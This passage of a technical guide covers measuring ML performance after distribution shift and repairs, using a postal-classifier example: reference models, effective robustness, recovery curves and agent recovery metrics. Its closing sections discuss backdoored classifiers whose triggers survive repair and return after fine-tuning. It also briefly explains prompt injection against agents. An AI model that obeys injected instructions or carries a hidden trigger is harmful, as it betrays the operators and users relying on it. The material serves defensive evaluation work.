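| Another US session (Terraref 2) | 16.0 per cent | 34.7 per cent | 18.7 points |
| All 21 sessions | 49.6 per cent | 63.3 per cent | 13.7 points |

If the pass mark were 60 per cent everywhere, the unrepaired detector would pass on the Canadian fields, and the mark would be a sensible target for KSU 3. On Terraref 2, even the detector trained on photographs from the same session scores far below 60 per cent. Koh and colleagues attribute the low scores there to strong contrast in the photographs and wheat heads hidden under leaves. An operator with several sites therefore needs a reference score for each.

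For the postal company, suppose that a model trained on a mixture of old and new photographs recognises 95 per cent of bagged batteries. Then about 10 of the 12 lost points are recoverable. A repaired model that reaches 93 per cent has recovered eight of those 10.

### Reference models for language models

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) made comparisons of this kind for language models in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They sorted real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the replies, by time, type of user and region. They then trained three smaller open models on one slice of the data and tested them on another. For each test they also trained an "oracle", a reference model trained on data like the test data. GPT-4o judged whether the model or its oracle gave the better reply to each of 100 prompts.

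Seegmiller and Preum found that models trained on one group of users lost 88 per cent of comparisons on another group's prompts and won 2 per cent. Across regions, models lost 88 per cent and won 1 per cent. The average "loss" of 73 per cent over all settings is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, not a fall in accuracy.

The comparisons between user groups and between regions are test-to-test, which was feasible because 5,000 to 10,000 prompts were enough to train each model. They are also symmetric, in that the model for each of the eight user groups was the oracle on its own group's prompts and the outsider on the other seven groups' prompts. A model that was simply better than the rest would have done better in both roles, so differences in general quality can't explain a result of 88 to 2.

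The results over time are less clear. Models trained on earlier months lost 44 per cent of comparisons and won 37 per cent. Two equally good models that tied as often would each lose about 41 per cent, so the loss rate looks alarming only when reported without the win rate. Comparing pairs of models trained on identical data would show how large a gap between wins and losses chance can produce.

The choice of comparison may also have kept the gap small. The oracle was trained on every month up to and including the test month, a mixed-to-test design, so its training data covered some of the same periods as the older model's. On a measure of text similarity where identical sets score 1, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than prompts from different months (0.54), yet the loss rate between user groups was twice the rate between months. As a comparison group for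 the similarity measure, Seegmiller and Preum used 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection. These pairs scored 0.96 on average, so ordinary sampling does not explain either figure.

### Effective and relative robustness

An operator that can't train a reference model may compare its system with existing models. Taori and colleagues studied how to do this using 204 models built to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. In their example, model A scores 80 per cent on the original test and 75 on the shifted test, while model B scores 90 and 76. A has the smaller drop, 5 points against 14, but B is still more accurate on the shifted test.

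To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues ask how well an ordinary model with the same original score would do on the shifted data. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted accuracy expected from the original one. They estimated β from 78 models trained in the standard way. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the scores of these models lie close to a straight line, and β is the value on that line.

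Suppose ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the original test get 71 on the shifted one, and those that score 90 get 85. Model A scores 80 on the original test and 75 on the shifted one, so its effective robustness is 75 − 71 = 4 points, which is better than expected. Model B scores 90 and 76, so its effective robustness is 76 − 85 = −9 points, which is worse than expected even though B classifies more of the shifted images correctly than A.

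Relative robustness measures what an intervention, such as a repair, does to accuracy on the shifted data:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f is the model before the intervention and f′ the model after it. If B is the original model and A is the repaired version, τ is 75 − 76 = −1. The repair has raised effective robustness by 13 points and made the model slightly worse at its present job. Something similar happened in Taori and colleagues' tests on neighbouring frames of video. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset, but a relative robustness of −8.5 points among models of one common design.

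All of the company's bagged parcels come from the shifted distribution, so it should accept or reject a repair based on the model's final accuracy on that distribution, and use τ to report what the repair achieved. A small drop in accuracy is a poor target because a model that was already inaccurate before the shift can have one too. Effective robustness is more useful for choosing between repair methods, since it shows whether a method improves accuracy on the shifted distribution by more than a general gain in accuracy would.

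### How the comparison group can create the result

The value of β depends on which models are used to calculate it. This choice became important with CLIP, a way of training image models on web pictures and their accompanying text. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost 12 points on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test with newly collected images, while CLIP models lost only 6. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of this advantage and concluded that the more diverse training images were responsible, with little or no contribution from the text.

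That advantage was measured against a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the original test. CLIP models had learned from other images, so the original test was already somewhat unfamiliar to them. This lowered their score on it, and therefore the score the line predicted for them on the shifted data, so they could beat the prediction without being unusually robust.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this effect can reverse a ranking. The paper compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, keeping the models and the shifted images the same while changing the original test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the original test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust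 when it was drawn from YFCC.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both original tests together:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two original tests, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted to the data. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 5.96 points to zero.

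Shi and colleagues fitted the formula to these same models, which helps pull their average towards zero. Stronger evidence comes from models they downloaded and left out of the fit. For CLIP models trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. A method that blends the weights of a CLIP model before and after further training kept more of its advantage, falling from 8.29 points to 4.68. They drew no firm conclusion from the blended models' result, because it is unclear what counts as a blended model's training data.

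This changes the explanation for CLIP models' accuracy on shifted images, but not the accuracy itself. An operator should expect the same problem when a supplier presents a repaired model. Suppose a supplier trains a classifier partly on opaque bags and shows that it beats every classifier trained only on January's parcels. Almost any model trained on some photographs of the new bags would also beat them. A fairer comparison group would consist of models trained on similar photographs. The company can assemble this group only if it knows what the supplier trained on, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work directly for models with private training data.

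The line can also mislead when the models have the same training data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that pooling unlike examples can produce the pattern in which models that do better on old data also do better on new data. They searched for coherent subsets of the shifted data and found some where the pattern did not hold. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an account of this work from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, gives the example of models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at a second, although their average performance there was high.

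*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* traces the pattern to the choice of test data. Models often rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a ship by the sea around it, which fail when the background changes. Many popular shifted test sets lack the changes that make these shortcuts harmful, so a line fitted to them reveals little about what happens when a shortcut fails. The company should therefore compare models on bagged batteries specifically. If it finds a bad subset by searching through many, it should confirm the result on new parcels, because a long enough search will find some by chance.

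### Replicas with different random seeds

Most operators have one deployed system and no collection of 200 models, but they can still build a comparison group. The simplest is a set of replicas, which are models trained on the same data by the same procedure but with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training). Replicas show how much scores vary by chance. In *WILDS*, models that looked for tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital averaged 70.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between replicas. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so comparing one run before a repair with one after it would reveal almost nothing about the repair's effect.

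Suppose the company trains five replicas on its mixture of old and new photographs. They recognise 93.8, 94.6, 95.1, 95.4 and 96.1 per cent of bagged batteries, which gives a mean of 95.0 and a standard deviation s of 0.86. The repaired model's score is 93.0. The company could calculate either of two 95 per cent intervals, using the multiplier 2.78 that applies to five runs:

- for the average of all such replicas, 95.0 ± 2.78 × s / √5, or 93.9 to 96.1
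- for one further replica, 95.0 ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), or 92.4 to 97.6

The repaired model's score falls below the first interval but inside the second. The second is the right one to use because the repaired model is a single model, so the company can't rule out that the two-point shortfall is ordinary variation between runs. That doesn't make 93 per cent safe, because the batteries the model misses still go on the plane. The company may prefer to deploy a better replica, after checking it on parcels that weren't used to choose it.

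This comparison assumes that repeated repairs would vary in the same way as the replicas. That may be wrong if the repair updated an old model while the replicas were trained from scratch. All the replicas learned from the same photographs, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different collection. The company should keep these replicas as a reference for later repairs, since comparing each version only with the one before can hide a decline across successive updates.

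### An unaffected site or user group

A site that the event did not reach can show what else changed over the same period. Suppose opaque bags have arrived at the company's northern sorting centre but not at its southern one. Between January and the end of the repair, the share of batteries recognised in the north goes from 97 to 93 per cent. In the south, where the original model is still running, it goes from 96 to 95, perhaps because the cameras are ageing. Subtracting the southern change from the northern one, a method called difference-in-differences, gives

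(93 − 97) − (95 − 96) = −3 points

as the loss that remains because of the bags. Without them, the north would have been at about 96 per cent. The mixed-to-test reference was 95, so roughly one of the three points comes from the greater difficulty of the bags, and better training could recover the other two.

This calculation assumes that the two centres' scores would have changed by the same amount without the event. The company can check whether the scores moved together in earlier months, although that does not prove they would have continued to. It should compare changes rather than levels, because groups can differ in difficulty from the start. For instance, Koh and colleagues tested models that detect abusive comments and found much lower accuracy for some demographic groups than on average. They warned that noisier labels might explain part of the gap, as people may disagree more often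 about comments that mention certain groups.

Adjusting for measured differences, such as parcel size, helps only if the important differences have been measured. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies this problem for language models, where established methods correct only for differences that a model can capture from the text. The paper's method can estimate how strong the missing variables are when correct answers for the new data are available. The same problem arises if a sorting centre has different lighting and nobody has recorded it.

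If the company also installs the repaired model at the unaffected southern site, the score there will reflect the repair as well as the background trend. The company can avoid this by keeping the original model in use there.

### The same repair without the event

A repair usually changes several things at once. The company adds 5,000 photographs of bagged parcels, trains for longer and picks new training settings, any of which might have improved a healthy model too. To check whether they would have, it can give the same repair to a copy of the southern model and test the copy on southern parcels. Shaker and Hüllermeier make a related comparison in their two-stream design, which compares a learner on changing data with one on stable data over time.

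Suppose the southern copy's accuracy improves from 95 to 96 per cent, while the northern model's improves from 85 to 93. If the repair generally adds one point everywhere, seven of the northern model's eight points are recovery from the shift. But the southern copy made only 5 errors per 100 batteries, and the repair removed a fifth of them. Removing a fifth of the northern model's 15 errors would add three points, which leaves five for recovery. Both calculations assume that the repair's general effect carries over from a healthy system to a damaged one, and the company has to say in advance whether it will measure that effect in points or as a share of errors.

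A sham repair avoids that assumption by using the damaged system itself. It copies every step of the real repair except the part that is supposed to work, like a placebo in a drug trial. The company would take the northern model as it was before the repair and add 5,000 photographs of transparent bags to its training data, with the same amount of training and tuning as in the real repair. If the sham raises accuracy on bagged batteries from 85 to 88 per cent, the photographs of opaque bags account for only five of the eight points gained in the real repair.

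*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) shows why a sham repair is needed, although the study was not designed to include one. In one WILDS task, models classify buildings and land use in satellite images taken after the training images, and are scored by their accuracy in the worst region. Irie, Schlag and colleagues raised that score from 31.4 to 34.8 per cent by changing only ordinary training settings and saving the model more often. A method designed specifically for distribution shift had scored 34.6 per cent. Anyone who compared that method with the untuned model would have credited it with a gain that tuning alone could produce.

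The sham must also get as many attempts as the real repair. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to correct models that rely on shortcuts, and chose among the corrected versions by their scores on a validation set, which is data held back for making such choices. Those scores clearly overestimated performance on the final test, and in one case a setting with a better validation score did worse on that test. Where a minority group had only two examples, a long search could find a model that got both right by luck. If the company tries 40 versions of the real repair and one of the sham, the real repair has 40 chances to score well by luck. Both also need a final test on parcels that nobody used to choose between versions.

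## Measuring recovery over time

A test after the repair gives the classifier's score on one day. It can't show how many batteries went on planes in the meantime or whether the score is still changing. To see both, the company needs a recovery curve, which plots performance over time from before the event until the system has stabilized.

### Quantities read from the curve

Let Q(t) be performance at time t, B the baseline, θ the lowest acceptable level, and t_d the time when performance begins to fall. An evaluator can calculate five quantities over a chosen window:

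- depth of the drop = B − min Q(t)
- time below the threshold = total time for which Q(t) < θ
- time to recover = t_r − t_d, where t_r is the time when Q(t) returns to θ and stays there until the window ends
- area lost = ∫ (B − Q(t)) dt over the window
- final level = average of Q(t) after the curve has settled

Suppose the company normally recognises 95 per cent of battery parcels, accepts no less than 92, and has two plans for dealing with a fault. Under plan A it installs an old copy of the classifier, which recognises 55 per cent for two days while engineers adjust it, and 94 per cent from then on. Under plan B it keeps the faulty model running while it trains a new one, so recognition is 89 per cent for ten days and 95 per cent afterwards. Over a 30-day window, the two curves give these results:

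| Quantity | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 40 points | 6 points | B |
| Time below 92 per cent | 2 days | 10 days | A |
| Time to recover | 2 days | 10 days | A |
| Area lost | 108 point-days | 60 point-days | B |
| Final level | 94 per cent | 95 per cent | B |

Plan A's area is 40 points for two days plus 1 point for 28 days, or 108 point-days. If 1,000 battery parcels arrive each day, one point-day equals 10 missed parcels, so plan A misses 1,080 more than the baseline and plan B misses 600 more. Area is therefore the better measure of danger to the planes, while time matters more if the company pays for manual checks until the score is acceptable. Time below the threshold and time to recover agree here only because neither curve falls below 92 per cent again. One bad day on day 20 would raise plan A's time below the threshold to 3 days and its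 time to recover to 20 days.

In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) present a tool that calculates such quantities from any performance series scaled from 0 to 1. It computes average performance by dividing the area under the curve by the length of the window. They warn that a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one can have the same area. Depth should have its own limit where one bad moment can be disastrous, as when an autonomous vehicle's sensors fail while it is avoiding an obstacle. A long window also makes the damage look smaller, since plan B's ten bad days lower the average by 2 points over 30 days but by only 0.2 over 300.

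The final level can also mislead when an evaluator expresses it as a ratio. The tool offers two ratios. The first is the level after the dip divided by the level before, which is 94/95, or 0.99, for plan A. The second is the share of the drop that the system regained, which is 39/40, or 0.98. A system that fell only from 95 to 93 and then settled at 94 has the same first ratio, but its second ratio is just 0.5. The second ratio makes this system look much worse than plan A, although its level fell by 2 points rather than 40.

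Combining the measures into one score leaves open which should count most. Koenig and colleagues include a score that multiplies the lowest level, the final recovery, a term for average loss, and the ratio of the recovery's steepness to the fall's. They point out that this weights the parts implicitly, because the steepness ratio has no upper limit while the other measures can't exceed 1. A company that cares about missed batteries should set limits on area and final level directly.

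### The missing baseline

Depth and area both require a baseline, but the attainable level of performance may have changed after a distribution shift. Shaker and Hüllermeier call this the "missing baseline" problem in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, which studies algorithms that keep learning from a stream of examples. Even when researchers know a stream has changed, they usually don't know how well the algorithm could do on the new data. With real streams, they often don't know whether or when a change happened.

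Their solution is to take real data and control the change themselves. They start with two stationary streams, S_A and S_B, whose distributions do not change over time. Putting the examples of each stream in random order ensures this. A third stream, S_C, moves from one to the other. At time t it takes its next example from S_A with probability λ(t), and otherwise from S_B, where

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀) / w))

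This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The midpoint of the change is t₀, and w sets how long the change takes. About 88 per cent of examples come from the old stream at t₀ − w/2, half at t₀, and about 12 per cent at t₀ + w/2. A very small w produces a sudden shift.

The same algorithm then learns separately from each of the three streams. On the two stationary streams, its performance curves, α(t) and β(t), rise and level off at α* and β*, the levels attainable before and after the shift. On the mixed stream, its performance, γ(t), first follows α(t), then usually falls, and may climb to β*. Shaker and Hüllermeier treat reaching β* as optimal recovery because the algorithm reaches no higher level even when it learns from S_B from the start.

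They summarise the curve with two measures. Duration is

(t₂ − t₁) / T

where t₁ is the time when γ(t) falls below 95 per cent of α(t), t₂ is the time when it recovers to 95 per cent of β(t), and T is the length of the stream. Maximum performance loss is the largest value of

(S(t) − γ(t)) / S(t), with S(t) = min(α(t), β(t))

Suppose the attainable level of performance is 0.90 before the shift and 0.80 after it. If recovery requires 95 per cent of the old level, the algorithm must reach 0.855, which it can't do on the new data however long it learns. Requiring 95 per cent of the new level sets a reachable threshold of 0.76. In a stream of 10,000 examples, performance γ(t) falls below 0.855 at example 4,200, reaches its lowest value of 0.56 at example 5,100, and returns to 0.76 at example 6,700. The duration is 2,500/10,000, or 0.25 of the stream. The maximum loss relative to the new level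 is (0.80 − 0.56)/0.80, or 0.30. Relative to the old level it would be 0.38, because that figure also includes the greater difficulty of the new data.

Changing the start and end thresholds solves the main problem but leaves some awkward cases. If performance slides from 0.90 to 0.80 without going below 0.76, the curve has a starting time but never returns to 0.76 from below. The evaluator has to decide beforehand to count this as a duration of zero. Shifts towards easier data are a bigger problem. If the attainable level rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the algorithm stays at 0.80, it never falls below the starting threshold of 0.76, and its duration and maximum loss are both zero. These scores look perfect even though the algorithm has failed to adapt, so the evaluator must also report the final level against β*. Duration also depends on the length of the stream, so the same recovery would score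 0.125 in a stream of 20,000 examples.

Shaker and Hüllermeier also calculate how much performance an ideal learner could keep during the change. A model trained on the old stream gets a share α* of old examples right and, in the worst case, none of the new ones. The reverse holds for a model trained on the new stream. Choosing the better of the two at each moment therefore guarantees at least

max{λ(t)α*, (1 − λ(t))β*}

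In the example, this floor is lowest, at 0.42, when 47 per cent of examples are old. The algorithm's lowest value, 0.56, is above it. An algorithm that drops below the floor has done worse than a rule that switches between two fixed models.

In these experiments, the length of the stream and the direction of the change strongly affected which algorithms recovered. One experiment used 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms and reversed the labels "edible" and "poisonous" in the second stream. A decision-tree method recovered after a drastic drop in performance. Another experiment made the same kind of reversal with 683 breast-cancer cases, and neither of the two tree methods recovered, apparently because the stream ended before they could rebuild their trees. A method that stores past examples and predicts from similar ones recovered well in every experiment. Another method recovered when the task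 became easier but not when it became harder.

A company can't replay its own shift this way while parcels are arriving, but it can estimate the new attainable level with a reference model trained partly on new data, as in the WILDS comparisons. If that model recognises 95 per cent of bagged batteries, then 95 per cent of the attainable level is a recognition rate of about 90 per cent.

### An undisturbed twin

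In a simulator, the evaluator can run the system with and without the disturbance and use the undisturbed run as the baseline at every moment. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, did this with an agent that relieves overloaded lines on a small simulated power grid. They falsified the measurements the agent received without altering the grid directly. One disturbance introduced random errors and missing values, another made small calculated changes at every step, and a third used an attacking agent trained to do damage. The agent's reward, or score, varies with electricity demand even without a disturbance, and comparing it with an undisturbed run under the same demand accounts for much of that variation.

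Tjhay and colleagues measured the area between the two reward curves. They also measured degradation time, from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration time, from there to the highest reward that follows. In one case, degradation took about 190 steps and restoration about 110. But every series has a highest point after its lowest, even if the agent is still far behind its twin, so a restoration time doesn't mean the agent recovered. Gains also cancel losses in the area formula, and the disturbed agent did outscore its twin at some steps.

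The results show that these measures can miss a collapse. The trained attacker cut the agent's total reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30 per cent of their undisturbed values. Random errors, with a 40 per cent chance of a new one at each step, left total reward and survival time above 90 per cent. Yet the area lost per 1,000 steps was smaller for the trained attacker (109) than for random errors (146), and degradation times were similar, at 424 and 436 steps respectively. This is probably because an episode ends when the grid fails, so the curve excludes the time after a blackout. An evaluator should count that time as zero performance or report the failures separately.

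The averages only partly support the paper's conclusion that the small calculated changes caused longer declines and recoveries than the random errors. The calculated changes led to a decline of 476 steps and a recovery of 467, compared with 479 and 527 when there was a 20 per cent chance of random errors.

Tjhay and colleagues compared the state of the disturbed grid with that of its twin and found that larger divergences did not always take longer to recover from. In one run with the trained attacker, the grid returned to the twin's state about 20 steps after a large divergence, but took about 200 steps to come close again after a smaller one.

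### Thresholds from the system's own record

Live systems seldom have a twin, so operators often take the reference level from the system's own record. Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021), in *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, take it from the period after the drop. Their measure, Sample Restoration, is the number of examples that arrive between the start of the shift and the moment when accuracy reaches

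r = p × (best accuracy after the lowest point)

where p is a chosen fraction. The evaluator doesn't need to know the attainable level, but a model that recovers badly gets an easy target. With p = 0.9, a model whose best later accuracy is 0.80 has to reach 0.72, while a model that never exceeds 0.60 has to reach only 0.54. The second model may therefore appear to recover faster. The measure is fair only between models that end at similar levels.

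Counting examples does avoid treating two models as equally fast when one needs far more data to recover. Kozal and colleagues found that models learning in batches needed about the same number of updates to recover, regardless of batch size. If two models each need ten updates, they look equally fast on a chart with updates along the horizontal axis, even though one with batches of 500 recovers after 5,000 examples and one with batches of 10,000 recovers after 100,000.

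Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, set the recovery threshold from scores before the disruption and require later scores to stay at or above it for a sustained period. Their robot arm learns to sort coloured objects by watching a person, who takes over when the robot is unsure or wrong. Its score is the share of the last five objects that it sorted by itself. Once the robot was working steadily, they switched off the lamps that lit the objects for its camera. The lowest score in the steady period, 0.40, became the threshold. Because the steady period had lasted for 34 objects, they declared recovery only after the score had stayed at or above 0.40 for at least 34 objects.

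The waiting period protects against counting a lucky return above the threshold as recovery, but the threshold is lax, because a robot that leaves three out of five objects to a person still passes. During the disruption, the score was below the threshold for only 23 of 82 objects, yet the person had to step in for 44 of the 82. The lowest score also tends to fall as the steady period gets longer, because a longer record has more chances to include a bad moment. A low percentile of scores over a fixed period would be a more stable threshold.

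Switching the lamps back on caused a second drop, because the robot had adapted to the dark. The robot recovered again, but an evaluator who stopped measuring after the first recovery would have missed the second drop. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that repeated disruptions caused the robot to forget some of what it had learned. The postal company could have the same problem if sellers return to transparent bags after its classifier has adapted to opaque ones. The company should keep measuring until the cause of the event has gone and the system has settled again.

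### Predicting the rest of the curve

Sometimes the company has to plan further repairs before the curve has levelled off. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) subjected an image classifier to two adversarial attacks, retrained it in rounds, and fitted predictive models to the results. They used reliability models from software engineering, which describe how testers discover faults over time, and counted misclassifications as faults. These models were more accurate when they included covariates, which are measured conditions that may affect the result. Faddi and colleagues also used resilience models, which describe how performance declines and recovers. The best of these was a linear regression with interactions between covariates.

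An interaction means that the effect of one condition depends on another. With invented numbers, the company might predict the change in accuracy during a round as

ΔQ = −0.30a + 0.02r + 0.10ar

where a is the share of parcels that attackers have altered and r is the number of corrective photographs in thousands. If a is 0.2, 1,000 photographs leave accuracy 2 points lower at the end of the round, while 3,000 raise it by 6 points. Each extra thousand is worth 4 points in this attack, but only 2 when there is no attack. A model without the last term would have to give the photographs the same value in both situations.

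Faddi and colleagues show which kind of model predicted best in their experiment, but to decide when to stop retraining, the company also needs to know how large the prediction errors are. It can test this by fitting the model to early rounds and predicting later ones. Even small errors in that test give little assurance that the model will still predict well if the attacker changes methods.

### Agents that recover during a task

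An AI agent can make a mistake and correct it within a single task. For instance, an agent that is arranging a delivery may send a request in the wrong format, receive an error message, and try again. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium that also covers metrics for embodied agents such as robots, include a measure of this called multi-step task resilience:

MTR = (tasks with successful self-recovery / all multi-step tasks) × 100

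MTR comes from earlier work by AlShikh and colleagues. Its denominator includes tasks in which nothing went wrong, so an agent can raise its score by making more mistakes and recovering from some of them. For example, a careful agent that makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks and recovers in 9 of those completes 99 tasks and has an MTR of 9 per cent. A careless agent that makes errors in 60 of the 100 and recovers in 30 completes only 70, but has an MTR of 30 per cent.

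Dividing by the number of tasks with an error gives 90 and 50 per cent, which puts the agents in the right order. This rate still isn't a fair comparison if their errors differ in difficulty. An evaluator can deal with that by introducing the same faults for both agents, such as tools that time out or return error messages. The compendium's measure of fault robustness does so by running the same tasks with and without such faults:

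R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

Acc₀ is the share of tasks the agent completes normally, and Acc_fault is the share it completes with the faults present. An agent that falls from 80 to 72 per cent has a ratio (Acc_fault / Acc₀) of 0.9, but so does one that falls from 40 to 36 per cent. The evaluator should therefore report both completion rates next to the ratio.

Neither measure includes the harm an agent does before it corrects itself. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, detects the error and then pays the right one, it may count as rescued even though the first payment is gone. Both measures also leave out time, cost and human help. Lassiter and Bent list separate measures for these, including computing effort per completed task, the rate of human intervention and the severity of harm.

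A high rate of self-recovery is also poor evidence that an agent has recovered from an attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The agent may follow them without encountering any error to recover from. To measure self-recovery after an attack, the company would have to run tasks that contain the attack and count how often the agent notices it, stops following the instructions and undoes the damage.

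### Faults in the record

Random variation can make steady performance appear to dip. Suppose the classifier's true recognition rate is steady at 95 per cent, the threshold is 94, and the company checks 200 battery parcels a day. The measured rate will fall below the threshold by chance on about one day in five. Averaging over seven days reduces this noise but also flattens real dips, so a one-day fall from 95 to 60 per cent appears as a week at 90 per cent. The company should use the smoothed curve to judge the overall trend and the daily figures to find the lowest point.

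Automatic methods for finding dips can produce misleading scores. Koenig and colleagues tested their tool on four classifiers that identify gases in a pipe, measuring whether resilience improved from one dip to the next. A classifier trained offline stayed below the 80 per cent threshold throughout, yet it got the best score. Its score nearly doubled when they switched from treating the stretches between peaks as dips to looking for steady periods. With the second method, two other classifiers scored zero, and the last had only one dip, too few to calculate a score. Evaluators should choose the method before seeing the curves and check whether another method changes the verdict.

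Correct labels often arrive late. Kozal and colleagues give the example of credit approval, where they can take years. If the postal company learns what a parcel contained 14 days after sorting it, then on day 20 it has a complete curve only up to day 6. It should plot each result on the day of the prediction, because plotting it on the day the label arrives would make the recovery appear two weeks late. The first labels to arrive can also overrepresent errors, because misrouted parcels prompt complaints. Staff can avoid most of the delay by opening a small random sample of parcels every day.

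When nobody knows when the event started, the company may begin the curve at the date of discovery and leave out most of the damage. Suppose the fault lowered recognition by 10 points for 92 days before anyone noticed, and for another 14 days during the repair. Measured from discovery, the area lost is 140 point-days, but the full area is 1,060. The company can look for the start date by running saved versions of the model on stored, correctly labelled photographs. If the evidence doesn't identify a date, it should calculate the area for the earliest and latest plausible ones.

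The end of the window causes a similar problem. With a 14-day window, the sticker repair would count as a success because the relapse came later. The results also need to include systems that are still below the threshold when the window closes. If two repairs took 5 and 8 days and another is unfinished after 30, averaging the completed ones gives 6.5 days. The median of all three is 8 days and stays at 8 however long the unfinished repair takes.

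Finally, a score can rise because the people with the worst service have left. Suppose 40 per cent of battery parcels come in opaque bags, and the classifier recognises 85 per cent of these and 97 per cent of the rest, for an overall score of 92.2 per cent. If sellers who use the bags move to a competitor and the bags' share falls to 10 per cent, the score rises to 95.8 per cent although the classifier hasn't changed. The company can correct for this by weighting the score for each kind of parcel by its share before the event, which brings the total back to 92.2 per cent. If too few bagged parcels remain for a reliable score, staff can send test parcels through the system. The company should also plot the number of parcels of each kind, because the loss of those sellers may itself be damage from the event.

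## Testing whether the fault is gone or only hidden

The postal company's repaired classifier labelled 4 per cent of stickered batteries as ordinary goods on the first test, and 12 per cent after 30 days of routine updates. A recovery curve shows this relapse but not its cause. The repair may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights, and further training then revived it. Or the repair may have removed the backdoor, and the model then relearned it from stickered photographs in the update data.

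To find out whether the repair or the later updates caused the relapse, the company can give the same updates to a model that never learned the trigger. If that model's rate rises from 1.6 to 2 per cent, the updates alone can't explain the relapse, and the repair probably left part of the backdoor in place. If it rises from 1.6 to 11 per cent, the updates would have planted the backdoor in almost any model, and the company should inspect its data before it blames the repair.

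A good score on the first test is evidence only that the bad behaviour no longer appears under the test's conditions. The cause may remain. A residual fault is damage that remains in a repaired system even though the system passes the standard tests.

The weaker claim is enough if the weights stay fixed and the test covers the inputs the model will receive. A classifier comes close to meeting both conditions if it only processes images from one camera and the company will replace it in six months without updating it. The weaker claim is not enough for a model that someone will fine-tune (train further on new data), or for a language model whose users may ask it anything.

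### The standard pair of scores

Researchers usually judge the repair of a backdoor by attack success rate and clean accuracy. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers that detect malicious software, defines clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free test samples that the model classifies correctly. Both measures are needed because a model that answers at random can have a low attack success rate, and a model with an intact backdoor can have high clean accuracy.

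Nguyen and colleagues also use a score that combines the two:

DER = (max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Leaving the model unrepaired scores 0.5. A repair that cuts attack success from 98 to 4 per cent but lowers accuracy by 30 points scores (0.94 − 0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.82. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged but only cuts attack success to 34 per cent gets the same score. The first model may be too inaccurate to use and the second is still dangerous, so an operator should set separate limits for attack success and accuracy loss.

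Even a low attack success rate can come from testing the wrong samples. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack called Jigsaw Puzzle, whose trigger protects only one family of malicious programs. A tester who adds the trigger to a general collection of malware would find almost no successful attacks. Corrected accuracy, which counts every wrong class as an error, has the same weakness if the tester misidentifies the affected domain.

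### Why a repair that worked once may not work again

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but whether it works depends on how much of the original training data was poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor, at poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20 per cent. The paper tried fine-tuning both the whole model and only its last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a class.

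At rates of 10 per cent and above, fine-tuning the whole model and fine-tuning only the last layer both worked well. Fine-tuning only the last layer brought attack success below 5 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, attack success averaged 90 per cent before the repair, 74 per cent after fine-tuning the whole model, and 91 per cent after fine-tuning only the last layer.

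A smaller dose of poison was harder to remove, possibly because of how the models represented images internally. Min and colleagues found that with 10 per cent poison, the images with the trigger formed a separate group, so a new last layer could easily distinguish them from the attacker's class. With 1 per cent, they were mixed in with genuine members of that class. When the researchers reset the last layer to random values and trained only the rest of the model, average attack success at the low rates fell to 15 per cent, which supports this explanation, but accuracy also fell by about 3 points.

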